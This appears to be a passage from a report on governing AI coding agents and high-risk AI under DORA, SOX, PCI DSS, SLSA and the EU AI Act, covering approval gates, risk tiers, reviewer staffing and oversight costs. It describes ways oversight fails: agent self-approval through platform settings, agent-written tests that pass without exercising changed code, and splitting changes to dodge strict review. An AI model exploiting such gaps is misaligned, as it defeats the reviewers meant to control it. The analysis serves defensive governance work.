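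The word "functions" is looser than "persons" in one respect, because it could cover an automated approver. If a separate release team ran the program and developers could not alter it, the program might be more independent of the change than an engineer who approved it by hand. The word is also stricter in another respect, because a colleague with the same manager and deadline is a different person but perhaps not an independent function. The regulation does not mention coding agents, so supervisors will have to decide how far to accept either argument.

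Articles 20 and 21 also require unique identities for the people and systems that access a firm's information, and firms must be able to identify who did what at all times. The articles prohibit combinations of access rights that would let someone get around a control. At Bashi AI, the startup that prepared for a security audit, a coding agent approved changes through the technical lead's account. An EU bank that allowed this would struggle to comply with these articles, even if the lead had read every change. The PCI Security Standards Council also advises giving AI systems their own credentials, which a firm can track and revoke.

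In an emergency, Article 17 allows a firm with adequate safeguards to make a change first and document, reassess and approve it afterwards. A fix for a fault that paid every refund twice would very likely qualify, but a change rushed to meet a launch date would not.

### Sarbanes-Oxley and the preparer's own work

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires management to assess the company's controls over financial reporting, and at larger companies an outside auditor must give an opinion on them. The section does not mention source code or separation of duties. The software blog tianpan.co claims that the section forbids one person from both developing and deploying code, and requires someone other than the author to approve every change. Compliance departments may well tell engineers the same, but these rules come from audit practice.

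That practice starts from a framework for judging controls. According to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*, the framework companies use most comes from COSO, a committee of accounting and auditing bodies. It does not prescribe any technology, and COSO maintains in *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) that generative AI does not change the framework's foundation.

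Auditors then examine IT general controls, which include controls over program changes, on the systems that affect the accounts. According to KPMG's *From Theory to Practice* (2026), a set of slides for companies under the Act, a system is relevant if, for example, it creates or transforms data that ends up in the accounts, or if a faulty change to it could lead to a material misstatement. Refunds reduce revenue, so the refund code is almost certainly relevant, while a page of job advertisements is not. The company usually can't take the refund system out of the audit by having somebody check its monthly report, because the report comes from the system itself. KPMG warns that auditors will often insist on examining the system unless the check uses independent original documents.

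KPMG also reminds companies that a preparer's review of their own work "cannot be considered a control". The reminder concerns business processes in general, but there is little reason to expect an auditor to be more lenient about code. If the engineer is considered the preparer of the refund change, her approval does not count as a control, however carefully she read the code.

The second agent's review might instead serve as the control. *Artificial Intelligence*, by the accounting firm BDO, explains COSO's idea of "reliance", which occurs when management performs a control using an AI system's output without sufficiently redoing or independently checking the work. In BDO's example, an AI system matches accounting entries to their supporting documents, and management approves the entries after looking only at the AI's output. The engineer does much the same if she approves the refund change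 because the second agent found nothing wrong.

BDO does not forbid such reliance, but general controls over the AI system become much more important. The payment company would have to control who can change the reviewing agent's instructions and switch it to another model. If the engineer can do both, the agent's review is no more independent than her own. In *Controlling the Agentic Finance Function*, the consultancy Uniqus similarly warns about accounting agents that a single system identity able to propose, justify and post a credit combines duties a company should keep apart.

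None of this necessarily requires a person to read every line. UWCISA (2026), an assurance centre at the University of Waterloo, interprets COSO's guidance to mean that the human reviewer is the control, but that the review can range from redoing all the work when the risk is high to checking a sample when it is low. The payment company's simplest solution is still to have a colleague review and approve the refund change. It could also put the reviewing agent under another team's control and have that team check a sample of the agent's reviews, but it would be wise to ask the auditor first.

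### The Home Office requires one human

SEGAS-00020 requires "suitably qualified and experienced people" to review and approve AI-assisted code before it reaches production. AI tools cannot replace human judgement or responsibility, so although the second agent's review would help the engineer, she must still review the refund change herself. She cannot approve it just because the agent found no problems.

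A developer who properly reviews the AI-generated code in her own change probably meets the Home Office standard, which does not require the reviewer to be someone other than the author. Its sample text for a pull request states that the author has reviewed and amended the AI-generated parts. The Ministry of Justice's *AI Governance Framework* similarly makes the users of AI tools responsible for reviewing the output. The Home Office standard is therefore stricter than PCI DSS about requiring human review, but more lenient than DORA about the reviewer's independence. A team's ordinary code review policy may still require a colleague to review the change.

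The standard also requires teams to mark AI-assisted changes, for instance with a tag in the message that accompanies each change. This is sensible, since a rule for AI-assisted code is of little use if nobody knows which code is AI-assisted. The Home Office's *SEGAS Compliance* form records compliance with each requirement as "yes", "no" or "N/A". Each answer covers a whole codebase, so a "yes" is weak evidence that any particular change complied.

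### Counting people instead of authors

A rule that counts the humans who agreed to a change largely avoids the question of who wrote it. SLSA, a voluntary standard for protecting software from tampering, has such a rule at its highest level for source code. SLSA's *Source* requires at least two "trusted persons" to agree to each change to a protected branch, which is a version of the code that the organisation has placed under enforced controls. A trusted person is a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. The two can be the submitter and a reviewer, or two reviewers.

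The refund change involves only one human, so it fails the requirement no matter who the author is. If the agent submits the change under its own account, two people have to review it. An early version of SLSA's *Threats and mitigations* describes an attack much like the engineer's situation, in which someone proposes a change from one account and approves it from a second, "sock puppet" account.

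SLSA lets an organisation exempt a "trusted robot" from review, provided no one person can influence the robot's identity or code. One example is Dependabot, a program that updates the outside components a project uses. A coding agent that acts on whatever the engineer types fits this description poorly, although SLSA's definition does not mention instructions. The drawback of counting people is that every change still needs a second person, which many firms adopt coding agents partly to avoid.

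The payment company cannot assume that its code-hosting platform will count people this way. GitHub does not count an engineer's approval of a change she asked Copilot to write, but it can count Copilot's own approval if an administrator allows this. Since August 2026, Copilot can also be set to automatically review pull requests from bots, including those from its own coding agent (GitHub, 2026).

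Together, these settings appear to let a change go live without any human approval that counts. If the company used Copilot for both jobs, the approval gate could ignore the engineer's approval of the refund change and accept the second agent's. GitHub lets administrators choose which files Copilot may approve, so the company should exclude the refund code and require a second engineer's approval for changes to it.

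## How firms build oversight into the development workflow

Article 14 of the EU AI Act describes what an overseer must be able to do, and standards such as PCI DSS describe what must happen before a software change goes live. None of these rules specifies the screens, tests or job titles needed to comply, so engineering teams have to work those out themselves. Until they do, the rules have little effect on what they ship.

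### From a legal clause to a working control

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit for products much like the applicant-ranking tool. The researchers developed it with a bank's AI developers and compliance staff. It breaks Articles 9 to 15 of the Act and the annex on technical documentation into 94 checklist items and 488 questions, which developers answer with evidence such as test results and design documents. The questions are the researchers' interpretation and are not legally binding, and the toolkit has not yet been tested with users.

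One clause of Article 14 requires that overseers be able to override or reverse the system's output. Punzi and colleagues turn it into nine questions, including when an override is appropriate, how overseers learn that one may be needed, whether they can also change results outside predefined cases, and how the system logs their actions. At the applicant-ranking firm, the product manager might decide that a recruiter can move any applicant at any time. Engineers then build the control and write an automated test for it. The test moves a rejected applicant back up the list, runs the ranking again and checks that the applicant has stayed there, because a demonstration of the control wouldn't show whether the nightly update undoes the move. The firm puts one person in charge of fixing failures and blocks any release that fails the test, including when a coding agent has broken the override while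 working on something else.

The same method works for the other abilities on Article 14's list. The questions in the table below paraphrase the toolkit. The features, process steps and owners are examples of what the imaginary firm might choose.

| Duty | Guiding question | Product feature | Process step | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understand | Which anomalies must the overseer hear about, and how? | an alert that describes the anomaly, such as a sudden jump in rejections | engineers feed in faulty CVs before each release and check that the alert arrives | monitoring engineer |
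| Interpret | What helps the overseer read the output properly? | a notice when two applicants' scores are too close to separate them | recruiters explain sample rankings in a trial before any redesign of the screen | product designer |
| Override | Can she change any result, and does the system log it? | a control that moves any applicant and records who used it | an automated test blocks the release if a new ranking erases the change | head of the ranking team |
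| Stop | What happens to applications the system has already processed? | a stop button that also marks recent rankings as unconfirmed | the team practises a stop on a test copy every quarter | on-call lead |

Controls like these tend to fail without anyone noticing. The monitoring engineer changes teams and the alerts go to an inbox nobody reads, or the team skips the quarterly practice because of a launch. Punzi and colleagues warn that the explanation for a ranking may be unreliable when a general-purpose AI model generates it. A recruiter could then interpret the explanation correctly and still be wrong about why an applicant ranks low.

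A harder problem arises when the firm buys the model that does the scoring. The Act gives the firm only high-level documentation from the model's maker, and reserves the fuller version for the EU's AI Office and national authorities. The firm must therefore explain limits it may not know. The maker may also update the model overnight, which could change rankings without a pull request for anyone to approve. The firm can reduce this risk by fixing the model version where the supplier allows it, and by requiring approval before switching to a new one. Punzi and colleagues give such a switch as an example of a potentially substantial modification, which could require a new conformity assessment.

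### Gates, limits and ways to stop

A firm can require approval at two points, before a change merges and before it reaches customers. Reviewers check the code at the first gate and the whole product at the second: whether the override and stop tests passed, whether the instructions for customers are still accurate, and whether the design has changed enough to trigger new legal duties. Small firms often have only the first gate, so they can release several individually harmless changes together without anyone having considered their combined effect.

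Reviewers want more than an approval button. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a study of pull requests written with AI, respondents proposed that submitters provide evidence suited to the risk of a change before anyone reviews it. They also suggested controls on the review queue and sending each change to whoever owns the code. The study did not test whether these proposals reduce faults.

Gates fail in two main ways. Someone may have the right to bypass them, as the administrators at Bashi AI did, or the approver may approve a change without checking it. A firm can remove most bypass rights in an afternoon, but changing settings won't make approvers pay attention.

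Limits on what an agent may do alone take effect earlier. The applicant-ranking firm could let its agent edit code, run tests in an isolated environment and open pull requests, but give it no access to real applicants' data, live systems or the settings of the approval gates. Giving the agent an account without access to the live database is a much stronger limit than instructing it not to touch that database, because an agent may fail to follow instructions.

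Permissions fail when somebody sets them too broadly. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services, had an interruption involving its coding agent Kiro, which Amazon attributes to a misconfigured role, meaning a faulty set of access rights. The company argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. According to The Stack, a senior employee told the Financial Times that the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention". The two accounts are compatible, because the access rights determined what the agent could do and nobody intervened to stop it. Amazon then made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, though The Stack points out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access.

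When gates and limits fail, a firm needs to be able to stop the agent or roll back the change. A rollback restores the old code but does not reverse what the new code did in the meantime. If a faulty ranking rejected 300 applicants on Tuesday, a rollback on Wednesday does not undo the rejection emails they already have. The firm can find those applicants only if it recorded which version produced each ranking, so a rollback plan for a hiring tool needs a list of affected people. Someone must also notice the fault in time to stop the agent, so the alert in the table needs an owner.

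### Sorting changes by risk

Few firms can examine every change closely, so many sort changes into risk tiers, as Anthropic's Claude Code team does. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga et al., 2026) describes such a system in detail. Changes per developer at Meta rose by 51% in a year, and AI agents accounted for more than 80% of the increase, while the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. The company responded with RADAR, a system that approves some changes without human review and sends the rest to human reviewers.

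RADAR first excludes code that falls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, open-source code, and code that needs additional reviews. A firm subject to several rules should probably also check which code each rule covers before it estimates how risky a change is, because a one-line change to the refund code may be very safe and still need an independent approver.

A machine-learning model then estimates how likely each remaining change is to cause a serious incident, and ranks it against other changes. For code that people write, only the safest 5% qualify by default. Some AI agents get a looser limit of 20%, or 50% if they perform a narrow task with a good record, because they work from fixed instructions for jobs such as removing unused code. Each set of instructions must have caused no serious incident in the past 60 days, and has a daily cap on merged changes.

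In the last step, a language model reads the change itself. It approves the change only if it assigns every part to a safe category with a confidence of at least eight out of ten, and any sign of risk sends the change to a person. Approved changes from agents then wait for a set period, during which a person can still reject them. This puts a human on the loop only if someone checks the changes during that period. Approved changes from human authors can go live at once and be reviewed by a person afterwards, and some that meet stricter criteria need no human review.

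By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. Meta's engineers undid RADAR-reviewed changes at a third of the rate for other changes, and serious incidents occurred at a fiftieth of the rate. RADAR is designed to select safe changes, so these results are less impressive than they look. A fair test would compare RADAR-reviewed changes with equally safe changes that people reviewed, but Adams and colleagues don't report one. They present their results as observational. They also claim that the median time to close a change fell by over 330%, which cannot be right as written because a time can't fall by more than 100%. The 35% fall in the median time changes spend waiting for and undergoing review is more plausible.

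Risk tiers fail when a dangerous change ends up in the low-risk tier. Adams and colleagues give an example in which their scoring model flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 40% would be among the changes the model scored as less risky. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), which proposes "fast lanes" and "high-risk lanes" for pull requests, describes the same danger and suggests a separate check of the sorting decisions. A firm could do this with little effort by having an engineer read a random sample of the low-risk tier every week.

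Authors may also learn how changes are sorted. If large changes go to the strict tier, an engineer in a hurry has a reason to split one into five, and an agent can do this in seconds. Meta's daily caps limit the volume from any one source, but they would not detect several small changes that add up to a large one.

### Two changes to a hiring tool

Suppose the applicant-ranking firm adopts two tiers and its agents prepare two changes. The fix for employment gaps goes into the high-risk tier because it alters how the tool ranks people. A correction to the date format on customers' invoices goes into the low-risk tier.

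The times below are illustrative assumptions. The firm works eight-hour days, the steps follow one another, and nobody finds a fault. One engineer reads the invoice fix for five minutes. Two engineers read the ranking fix at the same time, for 45 minutes each. Its automated tests take longer because they also compare rankings for different groups of sample applicants. The firm then releases the ranking fix to one customer for two working days, while an engineer spends an hour in total watching the results. "Elapsed" includes waiting and work.

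| Control | Invoice fix: staff time | Invoice fix: elapsed | Ranking fix: staff time | Ranking fix: elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests and automated review | none | 30 min | none | 2 h 30 min |
| Approval before merging | 5 min | 1 h | 1 h 30 min | 4 h |
| Trial of override and stop controls | none | none | 30 min | 1 h |
| Approval before release | none | none | 15 min | 2 h |
| Release to one customer first | none | none | 1 h | 16 h |
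| Total | 5 min | 1 h 30 min | 3 h 15 min | 25 h 30 min |

The ranking fix takes a little over three working days, most of which is the trial with one customer. Dropping both engineers' approvals before merging would save only four of the 25.5 hours. A manager who wants faster releases might do better to shorten the trial or start it sooner, though the trial is also where the firm would see real recruiters struggle with the new rankings. The approvals could take much longer if the only engineer who knows the ranking code is away for a week.

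If the team makes 40 changes a week and two of them are high-risk, the controls take 9 hours and 40 minutes of staff time. Strict treatment of all 40 would take 130 hours, the work of more than three full-time engineers, while light treatment of all 40 would take 3 hours and 20 minutes. On these assumptions, treating the two ranking changes strictly adds a bit over six hours a week compared with light treatment, which seems a reasonable amount of time for a product that affects whether people get jobs.

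The example works only if the firm sorts changes correctly. Suppose the agent corrects the invoices by editing a shared function that reads and writes dates, and the part of the tool that reads CVs also uses that function. An American CV gives the end of a job as 04/01/2025, meaning 1 April. The tool now reads this as 4 January and wrongly records a gap of almost three months in the applicant's employment. If the firm sorts changes by the request's title, a reviewer approves this one as an invoice fix after five minutes. To catch the error, the firm has to sort changes by which parts of the product use the changed code, and put shared code in the stricter tier. More changes would then go through the more expensive review.

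All of these controls are company policy. Even once Article 17 applies, the firm will still decide how many people read a change and for how long.

### How developers oversee agents in practice

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers about what they actually do, which may differ from the workflow on paper. The interviews, held in July and August 2025, lasted about an hour each. Twelve participants used agents daily, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience. Twelve worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company, partly because confidentiality agreements made developers elsewhere reluctant to take part. The study did not test compliance with any law.

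The researchers identified four kinds of oversight work. Developers set limits before giving an agent a task, such as a list of things it may never delete. They planned the work with the agent and split it into small pieces. They could watch the agent as it worked, and they reviewed the result afterwards. This division partly reflects the researchers' questions, which asked about oversight before, during and after an agent's run. It is still useful because it includes setting limits and planning, which the usual picture of oversight as a final check leaves out.

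Participants put very different amounts of effort into configuration. One spent a great deal of time on it, while another used the default settings and had hardly looked at the alternatives. Most rarely watched an agent work. Those who noticed an agent going wrong sometimes found that correcting it didn't help, and one preferred to stop it and start over with a new prompt. A human on the loop provides little oversight if they could intervene but aren't watching. However, participants mostly gave agents small, quick tasks, and might watch more closely if a task ran for hours.

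The developers talked most about reviewing code after an agent had written it. One read and approved every line that would become part of a larger system, while others gave agents much more freedom on prototypes, which amounts to an informal system of risk tiers. Reviewing was tiring because the code was unfamiliar and because developers had to reread all of it after every correction in case the agent had changed something else.

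To cope, developers took four shortcuts:

- They checked the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed the plan.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code or the agent's summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they did not know the subject themselves.

Relying on tests is the most defensible of these, and one participant argued that with good enough tests nobody would need to read the code. But if the agent also wrote the tests, they may contain the same misunderstanding as the code. For the invoice fix, an agent could write a test that checks the invoices and passes without ever running the CV reader.

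Trust in an agent's code is harder to defend when the developer is working with unfamiliar technology. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and reported that "I reviewed every line and they looked legit". That review would pass an approval gate but probably would not meet the Home Office standard, which calls for suitably qualified and experienced reviewers. Another participant gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, although two agents can make the same mistake.

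Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to agents that produce more than anyone can read, rather than as laziness. They expect these shortcuts to conflict with legal duties of oversight. That seems right, but 17 interviews cannot show how common each shortcut is, and the study did not measure how many faults got through as a result. A firm designing its workflow should ask which shortcut a busy reviewer will take at each gate and make sure it is reasonably safe. If reviewers will rely on the tests, somebody other than the agent should decide what the tests cover.

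### Amazon's outages of March 2026

Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in one week, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). On 5 March the site was down for six hours, and shoppers could not check out or see prices and account information. Amazon lost 6.3 million orders that day, according to NDTV, which cites Business Insider's account of internal documents. It had lost another 120,000 in an incident on 2 March that showed customers the wrong delivery times.

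How far AI was responsible is disputed. According to the Financial Times, an internal document prepared for a meeting about the outages listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents since the third quarter of 2025, but someone removed the reference before the meeting. NDTV reports that Amazon's AI assistant Q contributed to the incident on 2 March. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the error spread further than they should have.

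The public evidence doesn't settle the matter. Amazon has an interest in protecting the reputation of tools it sells and wants its engineers to use, and the press accounts rely on documents that outsiders can't read in full. The accounts also partly describe different things, because "AI-assisted" can include an engineer who asks a chatbot for advice and then makes the change by hand. A rule that applies only to AI-written code wouldn't cover that change.

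Amazon reportedly requires senior engineers to approve some AI-assisted changes, though the company denies this. Rogelberg traces the reported rule to an email from Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of technology for Amazon's retail site. *Governing AI Agents*, a commentary from the Wharton business school, presents the rule as fact despite Amazon's denial and recommends that other firms require senior review of AI-assisted changes to critical systems.

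Business Insider described a broader measure, a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect customers. According to NDTV's account of the report, engineers had to get two people to review each change to these systems, record it in an internal approval tool and pass automated checks of Amazon's reliability rules. Treadwell called this "controlled friction". The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports both the reset and the company's denials, which may be consistent. If the reset covers every change to these systems, whether a person or an AI wrote it, Amazon can truthfully deny having a special rule for AI users while still requiring more human review of their work.

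On that reading, Amazon sorted changes by the damage they could do rather than by their author. This is probably the better rule, because it avoids arguments about what counts as AI-assisted and would also cover an engineer who acts on bad advice. Either way, the law did not require the extra review, so Amazon could choose which systems to cover and end the review after 90 days.

It is less clear that a second reviewer would have prevented the outages. According to the internal documents, the 5 March outage followed a change that somebody deployed without formal documentation and approval. An extra reviewer cannot catch a change that skips review, so making the approval tool impossible to bypass would be more useful. In the incident with the outdated wiki, a colleague who knew the system might have recognised the advice as wrong, but one who consulted the same wiki would probably have approved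 it.

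## Staffing and training the people who oversee

Whether a second reviewer could have prevented Amazon's outages depends on what that reviewer knew and was free to do. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires overseers of high-risk systems to have competence, training, authority and support, but does not define these terms. *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (2025), which reports three pilot studies, calls the practical meaning of these requirements contentious. Firms have to work out that meaning themselves until regulators or courts settle it. They face much the same problem with code reviewers, whom Article 26 does not cover.

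### What the overseer needs

Competence is the ability to tell a bad output from a good one. A recruiter who oversees the applicant-ranking tool has to know what makes a good warehouse manager, and also that the tool tends to misread career breaks. Many people know only one of these things. When Gaube and colleagues tried out their planning template, they found that detailed answers required people who do the task, technical experts, and people who know AI governance and ethics. A single overseer will rarely have all this knowledge, so she needs colleagues she can ask.

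Training should prepare an overseer for the particular system she monitors. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, in which the overseer collects clues until she has enough evidence to step in. Seeing ten of the system's rankings that went wrong, and finding out later whether her own corrections were right, would help her more than a general lecture on AI, which won't teach her which clues matter.

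Authority includes the access rights to change or stop the system. These are easy to grant, but it is harder to make people willing to use them. An overseer has little authority if stopping the tool delays 400 applications and the head of recruitment blames her for it. The template calls for written decision thresholds and escalation procedures. With a rule such as "stop the tool if rejections double overnight", she can follow the procedure without defending a personal judgment.

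Supporting an overseer means giving her time, information, a deputy and somewhere to send problems she can't fix. In Gaube and colleagues' hospital example, a radiologist corrects a faulty AI report, a clinical safety officer looks for patterns across many reports, and a clinical lead can suspend the system and report to the vendor. A customer of the applicant-ranking firm needs a similar chain for reporting problems, ending with the firm's engineers. The toolkit by Punzi and colleagues includes a question about whether the provider and deployer have an ongoing way to exchange feedback about oversight.

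The job also has to be bearable. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) warns that experts who used to exercise their own judgment can end up watching a system for long periods, which may be monotonous or stressful. A senior engineer who used to write code and now mostly reads an agent's code may well find the same. If so, the most competent reviewers could be the first to ask for other work, since they have the most alternatives.

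### Who gets the job

Article 26 doesn't specify a job title for overseers, and every obvious candidate has a weakness. Senior engineers understand the code and can refuse a change, but they are scarce and often responsible for the delivery date as well. Product owners, who decide what a product should do, can judge whether a change suits customers and can usually postpone a release, but many can't read the code, and their targets reward shipping. Risk and compliance staff don't depend on the release schedule but may not recognise a faulty ranking. A newly hired AI compliance officer has time for the task but may have very little influence.

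McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the United Kingdom about how their organisations handle these questions. All worked in organisations that already used AI in core business processes, in jobs ranging from data analytics and security to marketing and customer support. Ten of them wanted clearer lines of responsibility. Some described departments that wanted another department to take on AI compliance because they saw the paperwork as a distraction from their real work.

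Three participants reported that their organisations had formed AI councils or steering committees. Companies often set these up after introducing the AI, to look after privacy and governance. A council can bring together people who otherwise never talk to each other, but it meets only every few weeks, so it can't override an individual ranking when the AI produces it. It suits decisions about which systems to use and who oversees them.

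Two participants called for a mandatory oversight role, and some asked why the AI Act had not created an equivalent of the data protection officer. The GDPR requires many organisations to appoint such an officer, who reports to the highest level of management. The employer may not dismiss the officer for doing the job. The AI Act gives overseers no comparable protection, which seems to be a gap, because a recruiter who stops a profitable tool takes a personal risk. But a separate officer would be far from the daily work and would see few of the system's mistakes.

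Incentives came up repeatedly in the interviews. One participant argued that a shareholder can't judge impartially between profit and ethics, and others noted that bonuses often depended on obtaining compliance certificates. By that logic, a firm shouldn't give the overseer a bonus for fast hiring, or the engineer who approves releases a bonus for the number of releases. McCormack and colleagues recruited participants through their own professional networks and did not interview machine-learning engineers. The interviews are good evidence that these problems exist, but not of how common they are.

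Companies often add the role to someone's existing job. McClune (2026), in *AI’s human in the loop means you*, claims that the overseer is usually a current employee, and that some firms bring back senior staff they had laid off, as contractors at higher rates. This is an opinion piece and has no figures for how often that happens. A rehired contractor would probably have the competence for the role, but it is more doubtful that they would have the authority, because the company can end their contract if they keep saying no.

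One person should be clearly responsible for oversight, whoever does the work. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), a readiness guide for organisations outside the EU, recommends a named business owner for each important system and a documented oversight route that includes the legal, compliance, technology and security departments. This would reduce the confusion between two overseers that Gaube and colleagues found in their hiring case.

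### How many reviewers a firm needs

Even a highly competent reviewer is of little use without time to review. A simple formula gives the minimum number:

reviewers needed = changes × time per change ÷ review hours per person

Suppose a large company makes 2,000 changes a week, each review takes 20 minutes, and each reviewer can spend eight hours a week on reviews. The reviews take about 667 hours a week, so the company needs 84 reviewers. If coding agents triple the number of changes, it needs 250. A rule requiring two reviewers for every change would roughly double both figures.

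Few companies will hire 166 more reviewers. To handle 6,000 changes with the original 84, the company could raise each person's review time to almost 24 hours a week, exempt about two thirds of the changes from human review, or cut the time per review from 20 minutes to less than seven. If management does nothing, shorter reviews are the most likely outcome, because people can start reading faster without anyone deciding that they should, while the other two options require a decision that somebody has to defend.

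The formula also gives too low a number because it assumes that changes arrive evenly. In practice, reviewers might receive nothing on Monday morning and 30 changes just before a deadline. They can't use the idle time on Monday to review changes that arrive later, so a backlog builds up on the busy day and carries over to the next. The fuller their schedule, the longer they take to clear it.

In a standard queueing model, changes arrive at random and reviews vary in length. With one reviewer, the average wait before a review starts is the average review time × load ÷ (1 − load), where load is the share of available review hours already in use. The table applies this formula to reviews that average 20 minutes and adds the corresponding figures for four reviewers who share one queue.

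| Load | Average wait, one reviewer | Average wait, four reviewers sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 min | 2 min |
| 80% | 1 h 20 min | 15 min |
| 90% | 3 h | 39 min |
| 95% | 6 h 20 min | 1 h 29 min |
| 99% | 33 h | 8 h 9 min |

Raising the load from 80% to 90% adds only an eighth more work but more than doubles the wait. The table gives waits in review hours, so for someone who reviews eight hours a week, a three-hour wait lasts nearly two working days and a 33-hour wait about four weeks. The company's 84 reviewers would run at 99% load. With exactly 250 reviewers for 6,000 changes, the load would be 100% and the queue would tend to keep growing. To run at a more comfortable 80%, the company would need 105 reviewers before agents tripled the number of changes and 313 afterwards.

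Sharing a queue helps a great deal, but only if any reviewer can take any change. If each of the 84 reviewers knows only a different part of the code, the company has 84 separate queues. Teaching a colleague to review the ranking code might therefore shorten the wait more than hiring another engineer who doesn't know it.

Deployers can use the same formula. Suppose a customer's tool rejects 600 applicants a week and the manual tells recruiters to check one in ten, at five minutes each. The checks take five hours a week. Checking every rejection would take 50 hours, more than one full-time job.

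### What oversight costs

No one has a reliable figure for the cost of the Act's oversight duties. In November 2025, the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) stated that there were "no reliable calculations" of compliance costs because most of the Act did not yet apply. The main duties for high-risk systems still do not apply.

Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, gives a cost of €23,850 to €40,400 per high-risk system and attributes the range to the Commission without identifying a document. According to Mills, the range covers systems already subject to product-safety and quality-management rules, and other systems would cost more. The range would therefore be too low for the applicant-ranking firm, whose product is ordinary business software. Mills doesn't say how much of the cost is for human oversight.

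The 2025 staff document gives a lower estimate from the Commission's 2021 impact assessment, a theoretical maximum of around €10,000 for a company that follows standard business procedures, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verifying some systems. Without a traceable source for the higher range, a firm shouldn't present it to its board as an official estimate.

In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, the study behind that impact assessment, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) estimated a yearly cost of €29,277 for an average AI product worth €170,000. Human oversight accounted for €7,764 of this, or 26.5%.

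| Item in the 2021 oversight estimate | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| A tenth of an experienced data scientist's time | €6,400 |
| Additional software | €500 |
| 27 hours of staff time at €32 an hour, including 8 hours for training | €864 |
| Total | €7,764 |

There is no good reason to assume that the same share applies to the range Mills reports. If it did, oversight would cost about €6,300 to €10,700 per system.

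The 2021 figures are now mainly of historical interest. They concern a draft of the law and include work that some firms were already doing. Renda and colleagues did not know how many existing systems lacked oversight, what would count as meaningful oversight, or whether providers would have to redesign their products. At a workshop on their estimates for conformity assessments, most of the experts considered €32 an hour too low for AI specialists.

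The larger problem is that the estimate mostly covers a data scientist's time. A tenth of a full-time job is around four hours a week, less than the five hours the recruiters above need to check one rejection in ten. When people use a tool to make decisions all day, the customer's staff time is likely to be the main cost, and it grows with the number of decisions.

A quality management system can cost far more than oversight. Renda and colleagues estimated that setting one up costs €80,000 to €160,000. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff defended leaving this cost out of their assessment, arguing that most companies that make AI already had a quality management system. Ben Mueller, a policy analyst, included it in his own, higher estimate. The Commission's assumption is reasonable for a maker of medical devices, but less convincing for a small software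 firm that has never needed a certified quality system. Oversight may be a minor item in such a firm's budget.

### How firms train people and what they record

Firms have more experience with Article 4, the duty on AI literacy that has applied since February 2025. Later that year, the Commission surveyed companies that had pledged to follow parts of the Act early and received 44 responses. Of those that answered the question, 54% said they had additional costs because they were unsure what Article 4 required, even though they already trained their staff. About 36% put the extra cost at up to €10,000 a year and 17% at up to €50,000. The last two percentages are consistent with 13 and six companies out of 36, so they are weak evidence about businesses in general.

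Almost half of the respondents had more than 750 employees, so the European Commission assumed a much lower average cost of up to €1,000 per company, on top of the training that companies would provide anyway. These figures all concern the old Article 4, before the 2026 amendment removed its target level of literacy. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* sensibly recommends training suited to each person's role, but it still describes the article in its old wording. A firm that copies this wording into its policy would promise more than the law now requires.

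PCI DSS, a contractual standard for payment companies, requires developers of a company's own software to take security training at least once every 12 months. The training must suit their job and programming languages, and assessors check the training records and interview the developers. The required training covers security rather than the typical mistakes of coding agents, though a company could easily teach both in the same session.

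Neither Article 4 nor Article 26 prescribes a form for training records. In answers published before the amendment, the Commission said that firms need no certificate for AI literacy and can keep an internal record of what they did. For the recruiter who oversees the ranking tool, a useful record would list her and her deputy, the version of the tool they trained on, the date, and what each may override or stop. The version matters because a new ranking model may make different mistakes, and last year's training could lead her to check for the wrong ones.

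Attendance records are easy to produce and don't prove much. Participants told McCormack and colleagues that compliance checks were largely about having documentation and less about its quality. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) describes items a future checklist might contain, such as whether the overseer has received adequate training or knows about the tendency to trust AI too much. It warns that such a checklist may not reduce risk as the Act intends, and discusses testing whether oversight works.

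A firm can run a simple version of such a test by giving the recruiter 40 sample rankings, eight of them with faults that the engineers planted, and recording how many faulty rankings she finds and how many good ones she wrongly changes. A team lead can do the same for code reviewers by planting bugs in a copy of the codebase. The firm would learn more from the results than from a signature on an attendance sheet, although people probably look harder than usual when they know they are being tested.

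### Whether training helps people catch errors

Some of the clearest experiments predate today's AI and come from aviation and process control. Skitka and colleagues (2000), in *Automation Bias and Errors*, had individuals and two-person crews perform simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Participants trained about automation bias followed the aid's wrong instructions less often, but the training did not help them notice problems the aid failed to report. Crews did no better than individuals.

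The second kind of error is especially relevant to code review. A trained engineer may be more likely to question an automated reviewer's warning about a harmless line, but nothing prompts her to look for a real bug that the reviewer missed. This is a reason to have her read a risky change before she sees the automated findings.

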